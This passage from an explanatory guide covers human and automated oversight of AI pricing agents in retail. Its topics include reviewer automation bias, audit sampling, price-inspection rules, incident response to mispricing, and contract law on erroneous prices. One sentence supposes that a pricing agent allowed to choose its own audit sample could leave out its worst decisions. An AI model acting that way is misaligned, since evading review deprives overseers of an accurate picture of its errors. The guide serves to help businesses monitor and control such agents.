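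Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. A shop could easily miss this mistake, because a manager who keeps overruling good price changes looks careful. The shop can detect it by checking afterwards how often staff were right to overrule the agent.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks that matched their real jobs. A buyer who is responsible for the kettle department's profit may therefore be a better reviewer than a clerk who approves prices for every department.

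Workload can undo that advantage. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about. Evidence on time pressure is less consistent, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for giving reviewers fewer cases than for giving them a few more seconds for each.

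### Making reviewers think first

According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, people over-rely on an AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. A shop could show the reviewer a kettle's cost, recent sales and last approved price, and ask for an acceptable price range. Somebody who has just entered "$24 to $27" will notice when the agent proposes $20. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it suits a small sample of price changes better than all of them.

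Explanations are less dependable. The same research found that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A language model can write a fluent reason for a wrong price, so a link to the supplier's invoice is probably more useful than further explanation from the agent.

The shop should also test how well its reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to their queue. If they catch 15 out of 20, they probably also miss about a quarter of the real errors of that kind. The shop should tell reviewers that it does this, but not which cases are tests. Replacing the reviewers with a second agent would not eliminate missed errors, since the supervising agent in Project Vend shared many blind spots with the agent it oversaw.

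### Amazon's outages in March 2026

At least one of Amazon's problems in early 2026 involved a person acting on wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. Roytburg reports that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week. One left shoppers unable to check out or view their account information and product prices for six hours.

The Financial Times linked the incidents to AI-assisted changes, based on internal documents and emails. The Decoder's summary of that account, *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, adds that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. According to Rogelberg (2026), the newspaper described the meeting about the outages as mandatory. CNBC also obtained internal documents. Roytburg reports that in them, senior vice president Dave Treadwell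 acknowledged that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and promised "controlled friction" when engineers change the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon disputes much of this, including the new approval rules. It describes the outages as unrelated and the meeting as a routine operations review. It says that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code, and it points out that the Financial Times corrected some of its first claims. Roytburg quotes the company calling the tool in that incident an "agent", while the statement on Amazon's website calls it an "AI tool".

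The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice makes an AI-assisted change even if the AI wrote none of the code. They differ on whether this happened once or repeatedly, and outsiders can't settle that without the incident records. Treadwell's note suggests that Amazon's managers were more worried about AI than the company's public reply implies, but it doesn't show how many incidents there were.

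One such case is enough to show retailers a weakness in human approval. A senior engineer who read the same advice without knowing its source might well have approved it. A buyer could make the same mistake if an agent recommends $25 for a kettle because last year's supplier list gives a cost of $17. The approval screen should therefore show the source and date of each important fact. Ordinary code can hold back any price based on a cost the supplier has since replaced.

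### Keeping the benefit of speed

Human review slows a pricing agent much less if people approve only the changes that could do serious damage and check a random sample of changes after they take effect. Requiring approval for every change would take away the agent's speed, which is part of the reason retailers use one.

| Route | Changes a day | Minutes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds a hard limit: a person decides first | 20 | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
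| Flagged by the detector: a person decides first | 49 | 5 | 4 hours 5 minutes |
| Random sample: a person checks afterwards | 43 | 2 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| Everything else | About 1,890 | 0 | None |

One employee can do this work in just over seven hours. Only 69 changes have to wait, and more than 96% take effect immediately.

Waiting also costs the shop little on most products. If a supplier raises a product's cost by $1 and the new retail price is delayed a whole day, the shop loses about $0.30 on an average product. At that rate, all 69 delayed changes would cost about $21. The same delay costs $50 on a best seller that moves 50 units a day, so staff should review best sellers first. Some decisions can't wait until morning, such as marking down fresh food that expires tonight. The agent should make those within hard limits, without waiting for approval, and the shop can review them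 the next day.

### What a clean sample is worth

The random sample of 43 changes a day adds up to about 300 a week. The formula for missing an error in a staged release also gives the chance that this sample contains no errors. If 1% of changes are wrong, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If reviewers find no errors in the 300 changes, the shop can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its changes are wrong. For any sample with no errors, dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this upper limit.

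| Errors found in 300 changes | Upper limit on the error rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

A limit of 1% still allows 20 wrong changes a day. In the alert example, 10 changes in 2,000 were wrong, or 0.5%. At that rate, a week's sample would contain no wrong changes 22% of the time. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check 3,000 changes without finding an error, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

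The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If tests show that they catch only three in four, the limit for a clean sample rises from 1% to about 1.3%. And it assumes that errors are spread through the week. A fault that misprices 5,000 products in ten minutes on Sunday can do damage before anyone draws Monday's sample, so samples can't replace hard limits and automatic stops.

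Samples are still worth the effort because they include changes that no detector flagged, and without them the shop couldn't estimate what its detectors miss. A separate program must choose the sample, because the agent could leave out its worst decisions. The shop can also check extra best sellers, but it should count them separately so that they don't distort the estimate for the whole range.

The shop can use the sample to decide when to reduce an agent's freedom. It could restrict the agent to making recommendations again if reviewers find one serious error, or two smaller ones in the same week. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would meet the second condition by chance about once every 27 weeks, while one with an error rate of 1% would meet it in four weeks out of five.

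### How inspectors check prices

For decades, government inspectors have checked shop prices by sampling products. The American method is in Handbook 130, a collection of model rules from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not regulate shops. Under NIST's *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2026), an inspector picks products from different parts of a shop and compares the price on the shelf, the package or an advertisement with the price at the checkout.

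In a shop with more than three checkouts, the inspection works like this:

1. The inspector checks 50 products. The shop passes with no more than one error and fails with three or more.
2. If there are exactly two errors, the inspector checks another 50.
3. The shop passes if the full 100 products contain no more than two errors, which is an accuracy of 98%.

Inspectors check a sample of 50 items at smaller shops, starting with 25, and allow only one error. If a shop fails, the model rules call for another inspection within 30 business days and stronger action if the problem continues. A shop under more frequent inspection has to pass twice in a row to return to the normal schedule.

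Overcharges and undercharges both count against the 98% mark, but only overcharges can lead to fines or other penalties. A shop with two overcharges and three undercharges in 100 products fails, but gets a milder response than one with three overcharges alone. Inspectors can also act on a large overcharge, or one they confirm after a complaint, regardless of the other results in the sample.

Once there are at least ten errors, NIST also compares the number of overcharges with the number of undercharges. Honest mistakes should produce similar numbers of each. If nine errors out of ten are overcharges, NIST treats the shop as having poor pricing practices or other problems, even when 99% of its prices are correct. If overcharges and undercharges were equally likely, at least nine out of ten errors would be overcharges only about 1% of the time. A retailer can apply the same test to its agent's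 errors.

NIST warns inspectors not to use a routine sample to estimate a shop's overall accuracy. In a single sample of 100, a shop with errors on 5% of its products would still pass about 12% of the time, and one with errors on exactly 2% would fail about a third of the time.

Pricing mistakes were common long before AI agents set prices. *PRICE CHECK II*, the follow-up to a 1996 study, covered 107,096 products and found that one in 30 had the wrong price at the checkout, with overcharges and undercharges equally common. Stores failed about 29% of the inspections.

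These inspections test whether the shop charges the price it displays, not whether that price makes sense. If an agent prices a kettle at $2.50 on the shelf and at the checkout, the shop passes. An agent's owner needs both this check and a review of the prices themselves.

### Walmart and Dollar General

In March 2024 a technical fault caused checkouts in many of Walmart's American stores to charge some customers the wrong price. This was a failure of price accuracy, not a bad decision by an agent. A shop that monitored only what its agent wrote to the price record could miss such a fault, so monitoring should follow each price through to what the customer is charged at checkout.

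The far larger case concerns Dollar General, a discount chain with 21,000 American stores. The FTC and 20 states sued it on 26 October 2026, alleging that for years it had routinely charged more at the register than advertised (CBS News, *Dollar General overcharged millions at checkout for years*). Ten more states joined in November (Howland, 2026, *Majority of states now battling Dollar General over pricing practices*).

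The complaint blames old-fashioned labels and too few staff. Abasto's *Dollar General Lawsuit* explains that prices usually change every week, and that employees are supposed to put up the new labels during a five-hour shift on Tuesdays. The registers apply the new prices even if the new labels aren't up. Most of the regular price changes are increases, so a missing label usually means an overcharge.

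In 2023, Wisconsin inspectors found that Dollar General overcharged for 662 of 7,344 products (9%), by an average of 17% above the advertised price, according to IBTimes UK's *30 US States Now Suing Dollar General*. In Cleveland, FTC investigators found a different price at the register for 13 of 58 products. Regulators chose these examples to support their case, so the results may not be typical of the chain. Dollar General says that it aims for complete accuracy and that the FTC's estimate of harm rests on unsupported assumptions. No court has ruled on the allegations.

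The case also shows how little a shop can learn from complaints. Over 39 months, the company recorded at least 29,265 complaints about prices it had not honoured. That is about one per store every 28 months, so a manager who waited for complaints could have concluded that nothing was wrong.

Earlier settlements had required checks. One with the New Jersey Attorney General (2023) called for an internal audit of every store in the state at least once a year for three years, and for action if an audit found overcharges on more than 2% of the sampled products. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Dave Sunday Obtains $1.55 Million Settlement with Dollar General* describes a later agreement on training and sufficient staffing. Stores need staff to replace any missing labels that an audit finds.

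Electronic labels remove most of that work, though a label that fails to update causes the same overcharge. When raising a price, a shop can protect customers by updating the display first and the checkout only after confirming that the display has changed. When cutting a price, it should update the checkout first. In both cases, customers pay the lower price during any delay, and NIST does not count such deliberate undercharges as errors if the shop can confirm them at the inspection.

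An online shop has the same problem when a price rises after a customer adds the product to their basket. In the example shop, if customers take half an hour to pay, about 12 of the 6,000 units sold each day will have changed price before payment. If half of those changes are increases of $1, honouring the lower price costs the shop about $6 a day.

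## Responding when prices have gone wrong

A faulty batch of prices can cost the example shop far more than a few out-of-date baskets, and staff then have to act quickly and in the right order. Suppose that at 8 p.m. the agent prices 200 products at $2.50 each, and demand rises twentyfold to 50 units an hour. By the time an employee notices at 8 a.m., the shop has 600 orders of one unit each, and the warehouse starts packing at 9 a.m.

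### The first five minutes, hour and day

The sequence below is recommended practice.

| When | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| First five minutes | Whoever receives the alert | Cancels the agent's access to the price record, takes the affected products off sale, and pauses scheduled price changes and unsent supplier orders |
| First hour | Technical staff | Copy the logs, the agent's instructions and the wrong prices to a place the agent can't reach |
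| First hour | Warehouse manager | Holds every order for a product sold at a wrong price |
| First hour | Pricing manager | Restores the last prices known to be right, and checks them on the website and at the checkout before sales resume |
| First hour | Customer service manager | Pauses automatic confirmations and gives staff an approved answer for customers |
| First day | Senior manager, with a lawyer | Decides whether to honour or cancel the orders |
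| First day | Customer service staff | Write to every affected customer |
| First day | Stock planner | Replaces the false sales in the forecast and reviews recent supplier orders |

The person who receives the alert needs the authority to stop sales without asking a manager. While the 200 prices are wrong, the shop loses $725 an hour. Taking the same products off sale by mistake would cost it only about $20 an hour in missed gross profit.

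The person responding should take the list of affected products from the log of the agent's changes. Searching for prices that look wrong would find kettles priced at $2.50 but could miss products priced 5% too low. Technical staff should save a copy of the wrong prices before anyone rolls them back, because the rollback may overwrite the evidence.

The customer service manager must also control what the shop's service agent tells customers. If the agent promises to honour every order, the shop may have to do so, just as Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

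A shop that sells through a marketplace may not be able to hold its own shipments. In *Massive orders placed by buyers in bad faith*, an Amazon forum thread, a seller described typing 679.99 instead of 7,749.99 for four products on Amazon's Swedish site. One customer then placed 38 orders for 71 units. Other sellers replied that a seller can't cancel orders that Amazon's warehouses fulfil. The story is anonymous and unverified, but a shop can easily find out in advance whom to call at each marketplace and what that person can stop.

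The shop should contact customers on the same day, even if it hasn't decided what to do. In a short message, it can explain that the price was wrong, whether it has taken any money, and when it will decide.

### Why switching off the agent is not enough

Switching off the agent prevents new decisions, but other programs may still be carrying out the old ones. If the agent requested 5,000 price changes and the pricing software releases 200 an hour, 4,800 are still waiting after the first hour. The agent may also have scheduled a sale for Friday night. As well as switching off the agent, staff have to cancel the waiting price changes and check the schedule.

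Wrong prices also survive in caches, the temporary copies that websites keep so that pages load faster. If the copies last 15 minutes, a page can show a kettle at $2.50 for up to 15 minutes after staff have corrected the price record to $25. If the checkout reads the record directly, it then charges customers more than the page showed. Search engines and price comparison sites may keep their copies for much longer. The shop should keep the products off sale until its own pages show the right price.

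Each order is a separate record with its own price and payment, so correcting the price of a kettle doesn't change the 600 orders already placed. The warehouse will pack them at nine unless someone holds them. Any purchase order that the replenishment program sent overnight to replace the stock will also go ahead unless someone stops it.

Competitors' software can bring a pricing error back after staff correct it. If a rival's repricer followed a mispriced kettle down to $2.49, the shop's own repricer will cut the corrected price to $2.48 as soon as it is running again, unless a price floor stops it. Staff should check rivals' prices before switching the shop's repricer back on.

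### H-E-B's free orders

In early July 2026, shoppers at the Texas supermarket chain H-E-B reported that some online orders were going through without payment. Some claimed they got thousands of dollars' worth of groceries, according to IBTimes UK's *H-E-B Free Grocery Glitch Sparks Chaos After Shoppers Cash In* (2026). These claims come largely from social media, and H-E-B has not confirmed the sums.

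H-E-B suspended online orders for curbside collection and home delivery. It also cancelled orders, and videos showed employees putting the groceries back on the shelves. By Thursday 2 July the company was taking online orders again and had contacted affected customers, as Rocha and Ibarra (2026) reported in *H-E-B resumes curbside, home delivery orders after self-imposed pause, spokesperson says*.

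The cause is still unknown. A spokesperson told Rocha and Ibarra that the pause was "self-imposed" and had nothing to do with a software crash or a security breach, but did not explain why it happened. Their report doesn't mention free orders, so the link between the free orders and the pause depends on IBTimes UK, which describes a technical error. The two accounts are compatible, because a payment system can wrongly approve orders without crashing. Neither account attributes the failure to an AI agent.

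Suspending all online orders was much broader than taking a few products off sale, but it makes sense if the fault was in payment, which could affect any product. H-E-B also had an advantage over many online shops, because customers who order groceries for collection usually wait for a time slot, which gives the shop a chance to cancel before it hands anything over.

### When a customer can insist on the price

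A contract needs an offer and an acceptance. In American and British law, a price on a website is usually only an invitation to buy. The customer makes the offer by placing an order, and the shop can refuse any order it has not yet accepted.

The shop's terms often determine when it accepts an order. If the example shop accepts orders only by dispatching the goods, it can probably refuse all 600 at 8 a.m. But if its automatic email counts as acceptance, it may have made 600 contracts overnight. The customer service manager should therefore pause confirmations early, and a lawyer should review the email's wording before anything goes wrong.

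Once there is a contract, a mistake about the price doesn't normally release the shop from it. The main exception depends on what the buyer knew.

### The $66 printer

The leading case on this exception began in Singapore in January 2003, when an employee working on a training template accidentally changed a laser printer's price from S$3,854 to S$66. The wrong price appeared on three websites, two of them run by the online retailer Digilandmall. It stayed up for almost five days, until a prospective customer asked whether it was correct. By then, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers, for about S$15.5 million less than the normal price. Digilandmall removed the printer at once and told the buyers the next day that it would not honour the orders.

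Six buyers sued an online shop that had listed printers at the wrong price. They had ordered 1,606 printers between them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity*, a law journal's note on the case. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), nobody disputed that the website's automatic confirmations had, on the face of it, created contracts, but the Singapore Court of Appeal ruled for the shop because the buyers had known that the price was wrong.

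One buyer had chatted online with a friend who suspected a pricing error, and then ordered 100 printers. Others had looked up the normal price first, and one of them ordered 760. The court could use this behaviour to infer what each buyer knew, so it didn't need a confession. It also treated a buyer who deliberately ignored an obvious mistake as having known about it.

The trial judge had thought a contract was automatically void if the buyer *should* have known about the mistake, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. In the appeal judges' view, it is automatically void only if the buyer actually knew. If the buyer didn't know but should have, a court can still set the contract aside, but only if the buyer also behaved unconscionably.

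The example shop would have a weaker case against most of its 600 customers. The printer was on sale for less than 2% of its normal price, whereas a $2.50 kettle is at 10%, and some clearance sales go nearly that low. These customers also bought only one kettle each. A large order, or a message telling friends to buy before the shop notices, would be much better evidence that a customer knew the price was wrong, so staff should keep the order times, quantities and any public posts that spread the link.

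### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

When software places the order, the buyer may not know the price until afterwards. The Singapore Court of Appeal dealt with this problem in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over cryptocurrency.

Quoine ran an exchange and also supplied most of the regular buy and sell orders on it. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program, which then stopped placing new orders. Six days later, so few orders remained that the exchange's software wrongly flagged two customers as possibly unable to repay their loans, and began buying the currency ether on their behalf at the best available price.

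One of the sellers was B2C2, a trading firm. Its program normally calculated prices from other orders on the exchange, but its designer had included a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether in case there were too few orders. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold 309 ether for 3,093 bitcoin, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

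Quoine lost partly because its own terms made a completed order "irreversible". It had published a separate risk statement claiming a right to cancel trades at abnormal prices, but the courts held that this gave it no contractual right to do so. A retailer that wants the right to cancel orders placed at obviously wrong prices should therefore put it in the terms that customers accept when they order.

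Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. Four of the five judges considered what the programmer of B2C2's software had known. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that the mistake would count if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the program's offer. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the programmer must also have acted to take advantage of the mistake.

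The relevant period runs from writing the program to making the contract. *Algorithmic contracts* points out that someone who notices a mistake after writing the program, and leaves it running to exploit that mistake, can therefore lose the contract too. B2C2 won on this point because its programmer had chosen the fallback price mainly to keep the program working and didn't learn of Quoine's fault until after the trades.

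A retailer could apply the same reasoning to customers' shopping software. If somebody built a program to find pricing errors and buy before the retailer corrects them, the retailer would have a good argument for cancelling the orders. The argument would be weaker if a shopper asked an ordinary agent for a kettle under $30 and it bought one for $2.50, because the shopper and the programmer might never have thought about pricing errors.

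But the majority's test is based on a program that always responds to the same data in the same way. The developer of a language-model agent can't predict its purchases that precisely, so what the developer knew may reveal very little. The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and asked whether the mistake would have been obvious to a reasonable person. His test would be easier to apply to such an agent. Courts outside Singapore don't have to follow either approach.

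### American, British and European rules

| Situation | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price too low, order not accepted | The shop can usually refuse | The shop can usually refuse | Depends on the country |
| Price too low, order accepted | The shop can often cancel if the customer had reason to know, or if enforcing the price would be unconscionable | The shop can cancel if the customer knew; the position is less clear if the customer only should have known | Depends on the country |
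| Customer charged more than the displayed price | The customer can usually claim the difference, and the shop may face penalties | The same | The same |

Within the EU, whether a seller must honour a wrong price depends heavily on national law. In France, a displayed price can itself be a binding offer. German law lets a seller who acts promptly undo a contract because of a genuine slip, even if the customer didn't notice the mistake. In 2005, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this rule to a laptop listed at €245 instead of €2,650 because of a software fault, even though the shop had already delivered it. If the customer couldn't have known about the mistake, the seller may have to compensate them for wasted expenses.

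Overcharges are different because the shop benefits from its own mistake. If the page shows $25 and the checkout charges $30, the shop should return the $5 whether or not the customer complains. Some American states add a penalty. In Michigan, a shopper who reports a scanner overcharge can claim the difference plus a bonus of ten times that amount, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $5.

If the page itself showed $300 for a $25 kettle and a customer paid it, the contract is usually valid. Customers in Britain and the EU have 14 days to cancel most online purchases, but a shop that finds such a sale should refund the difference in any case. A shop that cancels orders when it has charged too little by mistake would find it hard to justify keeping the money when it has charged too much.

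A right to cancel also has limits. British and EU law can invalidate a term that lets a shop cancel whenever it likes. A shop that repeatedly advertises very low prices and then cancels the orders may also seem to be using false offers to attract customers.

### Honouring or cancelling 600 orders

If the example shop honours the 600 orders, it loses $14.50 on each, or $8,700 in total, plus the cost of delivery. That is about 18% of a normal day's gross profit.

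Cancelling has several costs. If the shop gives every customer a $5 voucher, it pays at most $3,000. If a fifth of the customers complain and each complaint takes ten minutes, staff spend 20 hours on them, which costs $600 at $30 an hour. Customers with a valid contract could also claim the extra cost of buying the product elsewhere, about $22.50 each.

| Cost | Honour all the orders | Cancel all the orders |
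|---|---|---|
| Sales below cost | $8,700 | $0 |
| Vouchers | $0 | Up to $3,000 |
| Handling complaints | $0 | $600 |
| Successful claims | $0 | $0 to $13,500, plus legal fees |
| Total | $8,700 | $3,600 to $17,100, plus legal fees |

Before legal fees, cancelling is cheaper unless more than 226 customers succeed in claiming $22.50. Few people would sue over that amount. A regulator's investigation or a joint claim is less likely but would cost much more, and even a few hours of a lawyer's time could consume a good part of the $5,100 difference.

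Lost customers may matter more. A customer who places five average orders a year brings the shop $64 in gross profit (5 × $12.80). If cancelling drives away 80 such customers for a year, the shop loses $5,120 and would have done better to honour the orders. Most bargain hunters who came through a shared link probably wouldn't have returned at normal prices, so the manager should check how many of the 600 had bought from the shop before.

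With these figures, a shop that has not accepted the orders can reasonably cancel them with an apology and a voucher. If it has already accepted them by email, honouring them is probably the better choice, because cancelling would save little and the shop's legal position is weak. The better choice also depends on the quantity ordered. At ten units an order, honouring them would cost $87,000, and the customers would find it harder to claim they had noticed nothing odd.

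Generosity is easiest when customers did not go looking for the fault and the shop can see how many there are, as in another incident at H-E-B. In December 2025 the computers failed at its store in Burleson, Texas, and the manager let dozens of waiting shoppers take their groceries home for free, according to the Star-Telegram's *‘Way to go HEB!’ Computer glitch leads to free groceries*. An online shop can make a similar gesture once it has stopped further sales.

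If the shop cancels the orders, it should release or refund every payment immediately. Refunding 600 payments of $2.50 comes to $1,500, which exceeds the refund agent's hourly limit of $800, so a person has to approve the batch. Returning an order that has already left the warehouse may cost nearly as much in postage and handling as the product is worth, so the shop will often do better to let the customer keep it.

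### Finding the limit that failed

After the event, the shop should use its logs to reconstruct what happened. In the example, the software detected the error after 12 minutes, at 8.12 p.m., when combined sales of the 200 products reached the alert level of ten. The shop had lost $145 by then, and it lost another $8,555 before anyone read the alert at 8 a.m. An automatic phone call to an employee on duty would have prevented nearly all of this loss, whereas faster detection could have saved at most $145.

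The next step is to check each limit. The price floor of $17 should have rejected all 200 prices. Suppose a supplier's file had listed the costs as $1.70, which lowered the floors too. Because the software was using the wrong costs, it didn't recognise that the sales were below cost, so the automatic stop also failed. The 10% cap on price changes should have blocked the prices too, but an employee had lifted it for a weekend sale and forgotten to restore it.

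The hourly cap and the cap on margin effect both allow a batch of this size. The shop therefore has two faults to repair: the price floors are based on unchecked costs, and the exemption has no end date. Replacing the agent would fix neither, but the agent should still be reviewed because it accepted a tenfold fall in costs without checking it.

The reviewers should also search earlier months for smaller errors with the same cause. A supplier's file that was wrong this week may have been wrong before, for products that sold too slowly for anyone to notice the error.

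### Before the agent restarts

The shop should meet these conditions before it gives the agent access to prices again:

- Staff can reproduce the error on a copy of the data and explain it.
- The repaired limits reject the same 200 prices in a test, even with the wrong cost file.
- No wrong prices remain in the queue, the schedule or the caches.
- A test alert sent at night reaches a person who can stop sales, and that person responds within five minutes.
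- A named manager approves the restart in writing.

The agent must then pass the replay, shadow mode and the small live trial again, which takes at least eight weeks. In the meantime, a simple program could set prices by adding the usual margin to each checked cost, and staff could price the best sellers themselves.

If staff can't find the cause, the shop should not restart the agent just because a few days have passed without further problems. It can let the agent recommend prices for people to approve while staff keep looking for the cause.

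### Whom to notify

The shop should contact every customer who paid too much, including those who haven't complained. It should tell suppliers which large orders resulted from the error. It should also tell the company that supplies the agent, any marketplace that showed the wrong prices, and its payment processor if it expects many refunds or disputed charges. Its insurance policy may require prompt notice of a possible claim, even before the shop knows how much it has lost.

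American, British and EU law generally don't require a shop to report an ordinary pricing mistake to a regulator, but other duties may apply. If an attacker changed the prices and also reached customers' personal data, British and EU law usually give the shop 72 hours from discovering the breach to tell the data protection authority. A shop that has settled a case over its prices may have to report new errors under the settlement, and a listed company may have to tell investors about a large loss.
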